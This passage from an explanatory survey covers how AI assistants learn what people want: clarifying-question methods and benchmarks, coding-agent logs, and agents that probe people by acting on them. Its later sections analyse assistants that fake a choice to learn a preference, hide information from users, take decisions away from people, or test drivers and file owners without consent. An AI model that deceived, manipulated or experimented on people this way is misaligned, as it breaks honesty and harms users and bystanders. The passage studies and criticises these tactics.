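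Preferences may change from round to round, but these guarantees hold only if the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They fail if preferences can respond to what the players do. Suppose there are three possible wishes and the owner has two buttons, which only send signals. Whatever wishes come up, some fixed code would have satisfied the owner at least two-thirds of the time. But the players choose their policies independently in each round, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there is always some wish they have at most a one-half chance of satisfying. If such a wish comes up in every round, they score on average at least one-sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code, however long they learn.

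With three wishes, the players could still reach the weaker 63% target, since 63% of two-thirds is only 42%. With five wishes and four buttons, the best fixed code satisfies the owner at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is just over 50%, so the players can be unable to reach even the weaker target. This proof relies on preferences that always change in the worst possible way. Real people's wishes don't, but they sometimes change in response to what an assistant has done, and the guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

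### Whether people play their part

Real people don't work out an equilibrium before they tidy a desktop, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Their reduction finds the best pair of policies for players who can agree on a plan before the human sees θ, and they call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players this way. There may also be several equally good plans. If the owner's buttons only send signals, swapping the meanings of two buttons gives an equally good code, but the owner and agent will fail if they use different codes.

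One reply is that people teach anyway. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which 12 people played the cooking game with two robots. They told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would just watch. Across all the games, the student did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It did significantly better in the hardest games, which had five recipes, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. But ten of the participants had a technical background, and the instructions had already mentioned teaching.

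Another reply is to model the human's policy instead of solving for it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant to work with a model of how people build, and it then helped real players who had no equilibrium to follow. The result therefore depends on the user model. The repeated game is more demanding, because its guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. The guarantee means that two cooperating programs could learn to coordinate, but how well an untrained person would do remains unknown.

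People may also not know their own preferences. The owner of a messy desktop may find out what they want only after seeing it sorted, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants a transparent image of the house they were supposed to build. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies an assistant for someone who is still learning what they like. In simulations, assistance reduced regret for most of the learning strategies the researchers tried. However, an assistant that wrongly assumed the person already knew what they wanted and only made occasional errors could do worse than no assistant. In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the researchers wrote that it isn't obvious how to build this kind of learning into practical algorithms, and that a test with real human data would have made the paper stronger.

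Assistance games can be useful even if nobody solves them exactly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell agreed with the host that the games offer a way to notice problems with specifying an objective and to check that an AI consults people instead of pursuing its instructions literally. A designer can use them this way without assuming that users will play perfectly.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids estimating a reward function, on the grounds that even a slightly wrong one can lead an assistant to do serious harm. It builds on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. The assistant tries to increase that influence over many steps, without deciding what the person should use it for. It would have a reason to keep the old files recoverable, but it might not know when the owner wants them gone.

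## Ask or act: clarifying questions from language-model assistants

When a request is ambiguous, a language-model assistant can act on its best guess or ask first. If the person will see the result and can object to it, the assistant can also act and expect a correction.

Take the file assistant again, with odds of 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of sorting and a reward of 10 only for the right plan. Sorting at once is worth 6, and asking first is worth 9 if the question takes 1 off the reward and the owner answers reliably. Now suppose the owner will look at the sorted desktop and say so if they wanted the old files gone, which takes 2 off the reward. Sorting first is then worth

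$$0.6\times10+0.4\times(10-2)=9.2$$

so the assistant shouldn't ask. Every owner has to answer a question, but only an owner whose wishes the assistant guessed wrong has to correct it. Asking first is better only if a question costs less than a correction multiplied by the chance of needing one.

This assumes that a correction fully undoes the mistake. Suppose the odds are reversed, so the owner probably wants the old files deleted. Deleting them at once is worth only 6, because an owner who wanted to keep them can't get them back by objecting. Sorting first and waiting for the likely correction is worth 8.8, and asking is still worth 9, so this time the assistant should ask.

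### Simulating the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). Some months earlier, *Value of Information* (2026) had proposed a similar rule for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. REVOIR can ask questions in free text and plan for corrections.

A question such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could be about the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. Nobody can list every meaning of every request in advance, so REVOIR has a language model write five guesses at what the user means. The model then rates from 0 to 10 how well each guess fits the conversation, and REVOIR scales the ratings to add to 1. These weighted guesses serve as its belief. The researchers preferred ratings to the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, because those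 probabilities can change with irrelevant features such as typos.

Next, the model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it plays a user with each of the five intentions in turn, which gives 25 simulated answers. After each simulated answer, REVOIR revises its belief, drafts the reply it would then give, and scores that reply against its guesses. With b for the current belief and b′ for the belief after the user's next message, it compares

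$$V_{\text{ask}}=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}(b')-C(\text{question})-C(\text{answer})\big]$$

$$V_{\text{act}}=R(b)+(1-w_{\max})\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(b')-C(\text{correction})\big]$$

Here R(b) is the expected score if REVOIR acts now, C is the penalty for a message, and w_max is the weight of the most likely guess. REVOIR uses 1 − w_max as a rough estimate of the chance that the user will object. In the file example that chance is 0.4, and the second line gives 9.2, as before. If the user can't object, the second term disappears. REVOIR asks its best question if V_ask is higher than V_act. Otherwise, it acts.

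The penalty for a message depends on its length. Users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message, which in the main tests were 100 and 50. Messages within the limit carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1, the highest score a reply can get, at twice the limit. A 150-word question therefore incurs a penalty of half a perfect reply's score. The formula doesn't penalize the interruption itself, so an assistant can ask any number of short questions without penalty.

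Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 200 held-out queries from CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries with a reference answer for each possible meaning. GPT-4o-mini played the user and scored the final replies from 0 to 1. Two rival rules used the same kind of belief about the user's meaning as REVOIR, but asked questions to reduce uncertainty. One weighed information gain against the burden of extra messages, and the other kept asking until the belief was concentrated enough. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, both came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, because they kept narrowing down the user's meaning after this had stopped improving the reply.

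A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, had room to improve from 0.49, its score when it replied without asking, to 0.62, its score when it saw the reference answer and only had to reword it. With REVOIR it scored 0.54 after about two questions. It also scored 0.54 with ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a short thought before each action and decides for itself whether to ask, but that took 3.8 questions. REVOIR's advantage on this model was therefore mostly that it asked the user fewer questions, and it required the model to process about four times as much text.

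### When the user can object

In a second version of the test, the simulated user could correct an unsatisfactory reply up to five times. The rules responded very differently:

| How Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to ask | Questions when the first reply was final | Questions plus corrections when the user could object |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, with the largest word limits | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Information gain, with the same limits | 9.1 | 10.2 |
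| Asking until the belief is concentrated | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 5.1 |

REVOIR often calculated that a question would achieve no more than a correction. With the smallest word limits, it cut its questions from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the combined total to 2.2.

Corrections may work less well with real people. The researchers had human readers play the user in logged conversations and say whether the last reply would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only eight of its 18 rejections. In six of the disputed cases, the reply looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the readers had been told to have in mind. An assistant that waits for such users to object will sometimes mistake a plausible reply to the wrong question for a success.

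Extra reasoning didn't make models better at deciding when to ask. With ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was raised above "low", and its correctness improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They infer that the models use the extra effort to compose a better reply instead of considering whether they have understood the request.

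Asking less can work better, though. With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by replying at once than any method that asked questions. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The scoring rules didn't penalise length, so covering every meaning was a good strategy. This is also reasonable for facts that take a line each, but not for a file assistant, which can't both keep a folder and delete it.

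REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another, as in Boutilier's ring of six outcomes. It also relies on a language model to predict what users will say. It performed well when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which its user model did not account for. The researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

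### Training models to ask

REVOIR decides whether to ask by simulating the conversation every time, which takes a lot of computation. Other researchers train a model to ask good questions without this simulation. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary training discourages asking. When raters compare single responses, a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question whose benefit comes later.

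They therefore judged each question by what happened after the user answered it. For an ambiguous query, they simulated several users who each had a different answer in mind. Each user replied to the clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If a direct answer scored as well as a question, they ranked the direct answer higher to discourage needless questions. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked responses.

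Zhang and colleagues measured the results by F1, which compares a model's answers with the full set of correct ones. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it always answered directly. When it always asked first, it scored 30.9 after training on judgements of single responses and 36.5 after training on the simulated outcomes. The simulated users already knew the answer they wanted, which someone asking a factual question usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies may still have contained smaller hints.

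Deciding when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. A version of Llama 3 that could choose whether to ask did so about 57% of the time and scored 29.1. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices. They predicted somewhat better whether its direct answer would be correct, at 61.9% against 55.4%.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, rewarded questions that made an ideal response easier to predict. GPT-4 saw a fictional person's profile and wrote the ideal response g to that person's request t. The model in training didn't see the profile and had to question another model that played the person. Each conversation s scored

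$$\log p(g\mid t,s)$$

where p is the probability that the original, untrained model gives to the ideal response after reading the conversation. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each request and person, kept the best one and trained the model on its questions. After two rounds, the model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made it worse at answering, and such a model could end up doing nothing but asking. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on the responses it gave once it had its answers.

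*CollabLLM* looks further ahead. To judge one response, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate the next few turns and score the whole conversation roughly as

$$\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\times\text{length},\,1)+\text{engagement}$$

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more, and a language model rates the engagement. Averaged over writing, coding and mathematics, the trained models did 18.5% better on the tasks than the best alternative. One alternative was the same model with an instruction to ask questions, which it sometimes followed when there was nothing to clarify. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but that was partly what the training rewarded. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with different assistants is better evidence. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time.

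*ADAPT* (2025) trains a model using a teacher that already knows the user's preferences. The teacher never has to ask about them, so a model that copies it learns to act as if it knew them too. The paper's method, ReflectionDPO, adds a step in which the model looks at what the teacher did and comes up with a question that could have revealed that this was the right action. In a simulated kitchen, the trained model satisfied 42.9% of the preferences of people who weren't in its training data. Without the reflection step, it asked few questions and satisfied 16.5%.

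Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the same kitchen to compare REVOIR with these trained models. The assistant has to make breakfast with more than 230 objects around it, for a user who might want non-dairy milk or drinks served first. These are the results for people whom the assistants had no earlier information about:

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
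| STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| ReflectionDPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, shown other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

When the examples included the user's own profile, REVOIR reached 58.8%. It had no training for the task and had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask along the way.

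The rule for when to ask explains only part of this result. The version of REVOIR in the table estimates separately how likely the user is to hold each preference. Another version used the same rule but guessed at complete lists of preferences, and without examples it satisfied 33.0% to 36.4% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. Always asking took 22 questions and did worse than REVOIR with two questions and some examples. An assistant also has to use the answers well, and knowing other people's breakfast preferences seems to help with that.

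Trained habits of asking may not carry over to other tasks either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted ReflectionDPO to CondAmbigQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.45, less than it scored without asking any questions. They suspect that the training favored questions that made the reference answer easier to predict but didn't improve the model's own replies. They also had few training examples, so training on more might give better results.

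### Questions to real people

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions about pictures, then tested it with people. They hid 1 to 15 details from each of a set of very detailed photograph descriptions and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. The trained model did no better than the original when neither could ask questions, so it hadn't simply learned to guess common details.

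In the study with real users, 76 people tried to recreate photographs by describing them to an assistant, which asked questions until they told it to stop. The trained model helped them get closer to the original picture with fewer answers, an average of 2.81 compared with 4.90 for the untrained model. But each question was about 21 words longer, and each answer about 17 words longer. Rounds took less time, 440 seconds compared with 534, but people read and wrote more. The study didn't measure how tiring they found this.

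These people could answer up to 15 questions per picture and could earn a bonus for good results, yet half the time they answered three or fewer. They also decided when the questions ended, so the study tests only the assistant's choice of questions. In simulations where the trained model could decide when to stop, it stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training it with impatient simulated users didn't make it better at dealing with them.

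Tests of newer coding agents still use simulated clients. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have to clarify a client's incomplete requirements and then build the software. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the nine, also plays the client and judges the results.

Records of real programming sessions show that coding agents seldom ask clarifying questions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), a user study that compared Claude Code with another assistant,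 also describes Claude Code's clarifying questions as sporadic.

These developers, then, mostly work with an agent that acts and waits for correction. That may suit coding, since people can usually undo changes to code. Many corrections may also concern bugs that asking about the user's wishes would not have prevented. But developers push back so often that asking more questions would be worthwhile even if each one took a fair fraction of the effort of a correction, provided that it prevented the correction.

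Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results from 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks became harder its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their own figure for asking was so much lower. The developers in their study are early adopters who share their logs, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic also had Claude classify the agent's reasons for stopping, and Claude attributed 35% of stops to offering a choice between approaches and only 13% to clarifying a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

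*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. It also reports that an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, produces many unnecessary questions. ClarifyGPT has a model write several versions of a program and asks about differences in how they behave. CONTRA's method filters out questions whose answers would not change what the program does. It balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the other methods with all four agents tested.

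How much people want to be asked seems to change with experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer watching the agent and stepping in rather than approving every step beforehand. In 32% of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections.

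## Testing people by acting on them, and what it costs them

Drivers who want to change lanes on a busy road can't ask the next driver whether they will make room, so most edge over a little and see what happens. An AI agent can test people in the same way. For example, a file assistant could put a folder in the bin to find out whether the folder's owner objects.

### A car that tests other drivers

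Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated self-driving car to learn whether the driver of another car is attentive or distracted. The car keeps a belief b about this, and at each step it looks for the movements with the highest expected value of

$$H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

H is uncertainty, so the first two terms give the information gain. The last term, r_goal, is the car's ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much that reward counts. Solving the full POMDP would take too much computation, so the researchers rewarded information directly and chose λ by experiment.

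To predict reactions, the car uses a separate reward function for each kind of driver. The distracted driver's function gives less weight to avoiding other cars. When nothing gets in their way, the two kinds of driver behave much alike, so a car that only watches learns little. Suppose the car initially treats the other driver as equally likely to be attentive or distracted, then nudges into their lane. An attentive driver would brake 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.82, and if they don't, it falls to 0.11. On average, the nudge gives the car about 0.40 bits of information about which kind of driver it is facing.

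The researchers tried three situations, and in each the car found its own way to provoke a reaction. It nudged into the next lane on a highway, braked in front of a car following it, and inched forward into an intersection.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against the probing car in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Compared with a car that only watched, the probing car estimated a significantly higher probability of attentiveness for attentive drivers and a significantly lower one for distracted drivers. Averaged over both cars, the estimates were 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, but these averages don't measure how much the probing helped. The probing car also backed off from distracted drivers by returning to its lane, braking less sharply, or reversing out of the intersection.

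The car learns that a driver is attentive when the driver brakes, so it gets this information by inconveniencing the driver. A distracted driver may not brake, which makes the test most dangerous for the people it is meant to detect. The car's objective penalises collisions but not the other driver's lost time or fright. The car already estimates that driver's reward function, but uses it only to predict the driver's actions. A designer could add the same estimate to the objective so that the car also avoids tests the driver would hate.

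Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people accept being probed by a car, and they warn that some may react badly. They also note that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, although their model assumes that driving style stays fixed.

Probing can help the other driver too. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the human driver had a better experience when the car learned by probing than when it learned passively. That method also assumes the person doesn't change in response to the car.

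More recent work makes it harder to assume that probing people reveals their behaviour without changing it. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a car that merges into traffic while working out whether another driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. In its example, the first probe makes "aggressive" look more likely, but after more probing the driver yields and the car concludes that they are probably cooperative. According to the paper, the probing influenced the driver's intention to yield, so the car may have pressured the driver into cooperating rather than discovered that they were already cooperative. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, makes a similar point about vehicles that talk to their own drivers and so help shape the behaviour they observe. Whether earlier findings about attention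 and trust still apply to such a vehicle depends on how it obtained its observations.

### Costs that the agent leaves out

In the file example with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, a perfect answer was worth 4 to the owner and an answer that was right 80% of the time was worth 2. Suppose that asking causes the owner a loss of 0.5. The assistant could also get a perfect answer by making the old files disappear and seeing how the owner reacts. This causes the owner an average loss of 5 from fright, interrupted work and time spent searching. The assistant counts only the time it takes to put the files back, as a loss of 1.

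| | Value of the answer | True cost | True net value | Cost the assistant counts | Net value the assistant calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Test | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

This assistant runs the test, which leaves the owner 1 worse off than if it had never tried to learn anything. An assistant that counted all of the harm would ask the question instead, and the owner would gain 1.5. This assistant would choose the test whenever it counted less than half of the harm (2.5 of the 5).

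An agent that compares many possible probes is especially prone to this mistake. Probes look better than they are when the agent has underestimated their burden on people, so it is more likely to choose them. Fright and lost trust are easy to miss because they may not appear in the agent's records. Even a designer who tries to count the burden on people can leave part of it out, as REVOIR's formula did with short questions.

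Now suppose the owner shares the folder with a colleague, who bears the whole loss of 5. The assistant can correctly count every effect on the owner and still prefer the test, because the test is worth 4 to the owner and the question only 1.5. But the test leaves the two people worse off by 1 in total. Learning the owner's preferences more accurately won't help unless the owner cares about the colleague. A standard assistance game has the same problem, because the reward belongs to one human and everyone else counts only as much as that human cares about them. The driver in the next lane is in the colleague's position. To protect people like these, it seems safer to limit which probes an agent may consider than to trust it to estimate the harm from each probe.

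### Limiting what a person sees

An agent can also test people by changing what they see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study when an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would do this. In these games, the human and the assistant may each see only part of what is going on. The assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal carries less information than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the true state, for example by deleting lines from a list.

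If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, the two can always do as well as possible without interference. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine that isn't keeping logs, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so an optimal assistant turns logging on even though this reveals its own failures.

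An assistant with private knowledge may do better by hiding information. Suppose a person lists the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the system. If it has no way to tell the person, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Someone who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, and someone who doesn't will still pick a version that works. If the assistant can send messages, it no longer needs to hide anything, though Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

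The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. In another example, someone is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and only a little about the brand. The assistant doesn't know these preferences, and later it will have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her. Both of today's computers are CPU machines, and her choice between them would reveal only which brand she likes. So the assistant makes one look like a GPU machine and watches which she picks.

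Suppose the right type is worth 10 to her and the right brand 1. With an honest display, she gets her favourite brand today, worth 1, and the assistant has to guess the type later, which is worth 5 on average. With the false display, she gets her favourite brand only half the time, worth 0.5 on average, but she gets the right type later, worth 10. The trick raises her total from 6 to 10.5. Asking her "GPU or CPU?" would give her 11 minus the burden of the question, so asking is better than the trick if that burden is less than 0.5.

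Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant may have many decisions to make, and that asking about each one would be a burden. The trick has the advantage of using a choice she was making anyway, but one answer about GPUs would carry over to later decisions just as well as one faked choice. The calculation also omits the effect on her trust if she finds out that the GPU machine never existed.

They prove that if both sides can send messages freely, there is always a best solution in which the assistant never interferes and the person takes what she sees at face value and picks what she likes. Messages from the assistant alone are not enough, because she has the information it lacks. This is a good argument for giving people an easy way to state their preferences before an agent starts inferring them from staged choices.

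Human error gives the assistant another reason to hide information. Suppose a command has two options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better, so a person who reads the summary values the better one at its average, 4. If the person chooses by the noisy-choice formula with β at 1, the summary gives an average reward of about 3.93 and the manual about 3.86. The manual does worse because, when it shows that the better option is worth only 1, the person picks the wrong option 27% of the time.

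Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person saw one quality of each product. The assistant saw a different quality of some of them and could hide products from the person. If the assistant had no private information, every product it hid reduced the reward. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five and so make the choice itself, even though it knew less about the products than the person did. An assistant that underestimates how well people choose could therefore conclude that it should take decisions away from them.

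The researchers use the word "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. That description doesn't fit the faked computer, which works as a test only because the person believes the display. The researchers suggest that future systems could tell users when they are interfering and let users override the interference.

### Questions that give the wrong impression

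People draw conclusions about an agent from its questions, and those conclusions can be wrong. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that is learning to put away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but is unsure how high to carry them. The question with the most information gain compares a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that leaves them unstacked. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the person sees dishes in the wrong place and concludes that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

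To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what people infer from its questions. Habibian and colleagues summarise what the robot has learned as z, which contains the average features of the paths it would now choose and how much those features vary. They assume that people expect questions to resemble this:

$$P(Q\mid z)\propto\exp\big(-\lVert(\mu_Q,\sigma_Q)-z\rVert^2\big)$$

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the features in the paths that the question shows. If both paths stack the dishes properly and only the height differs, the person should conclude that the robot understands stacking and is unsure about height. The robot then chooses the question with the highest value of

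$$I(w;q\mid Q)+\lambda\,b_H(z^*)$$

The first term is information gain about the person's preferences. In the second, z* is what the robot has actually learned, and b_H(z*) is the probability the person assigns to it after seeing the last few questions. A good question for the dishes shows one path that stays low and another that starts high and comes down to stack them. In simulations, robots using this rule learned as fast as robots that considered only information gain. Simulated people questioned by the information-gain-only robots learned no more about the robot than they would have from random questions.

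Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks with each method. They found the new questions significantly easier to answer and more revealing, but saw no significant difference in how well the robot had learned. In a follow-up, ten other people had to decide when the robot was ready to work alone. The robot had usually learned the task after two to four questions. With the standard method, people never became confident that it had and answered all 12 questions, while with the new method they stopped after about six.

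The standard method therefore made people answer roughly twice as many questions, although it picks each one to be as informative as possible. The studies were small. It might also be simpler for the robot to say, "I know where these go, but how high should I carry them?" As the robot's information gain shrinks, the second term outweighs it, so the later questions mostly show people what the robot has learned but still take time to answer.

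### Proposals that take work to judge

When an agent proposes something to learn from the response, people may reject a good proposal because they can't tell whether it is good. An owner who turns down a plan to reorganise 5,000 files may dislike the plan, or may not have the patience to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the probability of acceptance as

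$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)}$$

Here ΔV is how much better the proposal is than what the person has now, and d is how far it departs from the current version. The function g converts d into the effort of checking the proposal, ρ is how much that effort weighs on this person, and κ plays the same role as β in the noisy-choice formula.

To plan good proposals, the assistant has to learn ρ. It learns little from tiny changes, which anyone can check, or from enormous ones, which everyone rejects. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the effort of checking eventually outgrows the benefit, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is always one the person will probably reject. In their example, the benefit equals the distance, the effort is the distance squared, ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2.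 By their formula, the most informative distance is about 3, where the person accepts about 17% of the time and the answer carries three times as much information about ρ as it does at distance 2.

An assistant that aims only for acceptance would never make such a proposal. Zhu and colleagues compared assistants like this with one that plans two proposals ahead and considers what it will learn from each response. When distant proposals were hard to evaluate, the planner led simulated users to the result they preferred in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best assistant that looked only one step ahead. When evaluation was easy, planning ahead did not help.

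In a second task, the assistant could propose a final result immediately or first propose an intermediate step that would reveal which result the user preferred. The planner always proposed the intermediate step first and succeeded in 81.5% of runs, while an assistant that looked only one step ahead succeeded in 55%. An assistant that also looked two steps ahead, but ignored what it would learn in between, did no better than the one-step assistant.

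These scores count only the final result and leave out the time people spend judging proposals. In the second task, the planner raised the average value of the result only from 4.53 to 4.73, because even the wrong result was worth 4 out of 5 to the user. If the extra effort of probing first outweighed that gain of 0.2, the user would be worse off, despite the large improvement in the success rate. The intermediate steps were closer to the starting point and so easier to judge, which might keep the extra effort small, but nobody has tested this with real people.

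### Consent, and who bears the exploration

The eight people in the driving simulator had joined a study and couldn't be hurt in a crash. A driver on a real road can be hurt, hasn't agreed to be tested by a car, and may never know it happened. The car's owner may have accepted terms, but can't consent for other drivers.

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) discusses "autonomous experimentation", in which systems decide for themselves what to try on people. It applies three principles from research on human subjects: respecting people's autonomy, minimising the risk to them, and distributing that risk fairly. Bird and colleagues consider this urgent because autonomous experimentation affects transport and healthcare systems that large populations depend on. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly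 that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medical research has had since the scandals of the twentieth century.

Informed consent is hard to give to an agent that learns as it goes. A researcher can describe an experiment beforehand, but an agent that chooses each probe based on the last response can't. Describing a particular test may also spoil it, since a driver who knows that a car is checking their attention will be more attentive. People could instead agree in advance to a type of probe, with limits. The desktop's owner might allow experiments with folder names but forbid any that touch the files themselves. This works for users but not for strangers on the road, whom the agent can't ask beforehand.

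Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* describes gig-work platforms that tested different ways of scoring people's work and displaying their skills, which changed workers' ratings and how much work they got. Workers could opt in or out of such tests twenty years ago, but platforms now run them covertly, and workers waive their rights when they create an account. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency most in social-media experiments, a larger share than for any other factor, including the research's purpose and impact. Straub doubts that an ethical framework for transparency, consent and accountability will be enough on its own.

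Exploration also tends to burden some people for the benefit of others. Suppose a navigation app sends one driver down an untried side street to find out how fast it is. If the street is slow, that driver loses ten minutes and later drivers get a better route. Drivers may save far more time overall than this one loses, but this one had asked for the fastest way home. *the wisdom of the captured* raises this kind of worry about navigation apps and Uber, where machine learning may violate users' expectations without their knowledge, often expectations that the company itself encouraged. An agent that chooses actions for information gain will also tend to test the people it has the least data on, such as newcomers and people with unusual preferences. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, lists unequal treatment among the concerns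 of such research.

A burden is easier to justify when the person who bears it also gets the benefit. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-racing coach that sometimes withholds help and lets learners fail. The coach estimates each learner's skill from their flying and is designed to improve how well they will fly without it. In a study with 33 people, lap times fell by 27.9% after 40 minutes with this coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% with two other AI coaches. These learners crashed more than they had to, but the failures helped them learn to fly, which was why they had come.

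Some writers defend experiments that people haven't agreed to. An article at the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) points out that companies and governments constantly impose untested choices on everyone, and that few people object. If nobody knows whether A or B is better, trying both may be more ethical than giving everyone A on a hunch. The article calls the tendency to see risk only in the experiment the "A/B illusion". According to jefftk's *Experiments and Consent*, this defence works if A and B are each acceptable on their own, but hurting people or breaking a duty to them still requires consent. By this standard, Uber's self-driving car should not have been on public roads, whether or not anyone called it an experiment, because it couldn't recognise pedestrians.

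The defence covers a file assistant that tries two sensible folder layouts to see which one its owner keeps, but not one that makes the owner's files disappear, because nobody would choose to do that except to see the reaction. It also covers only some of the driving probes. A car that needs to change lanes has a reason to edge over even if it learns nothing, and other drivers expect it. The defence doesn't cover a car that brakes in front of someone only to find out whether they are awake.

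## When the agent steers the answer instead of learning it

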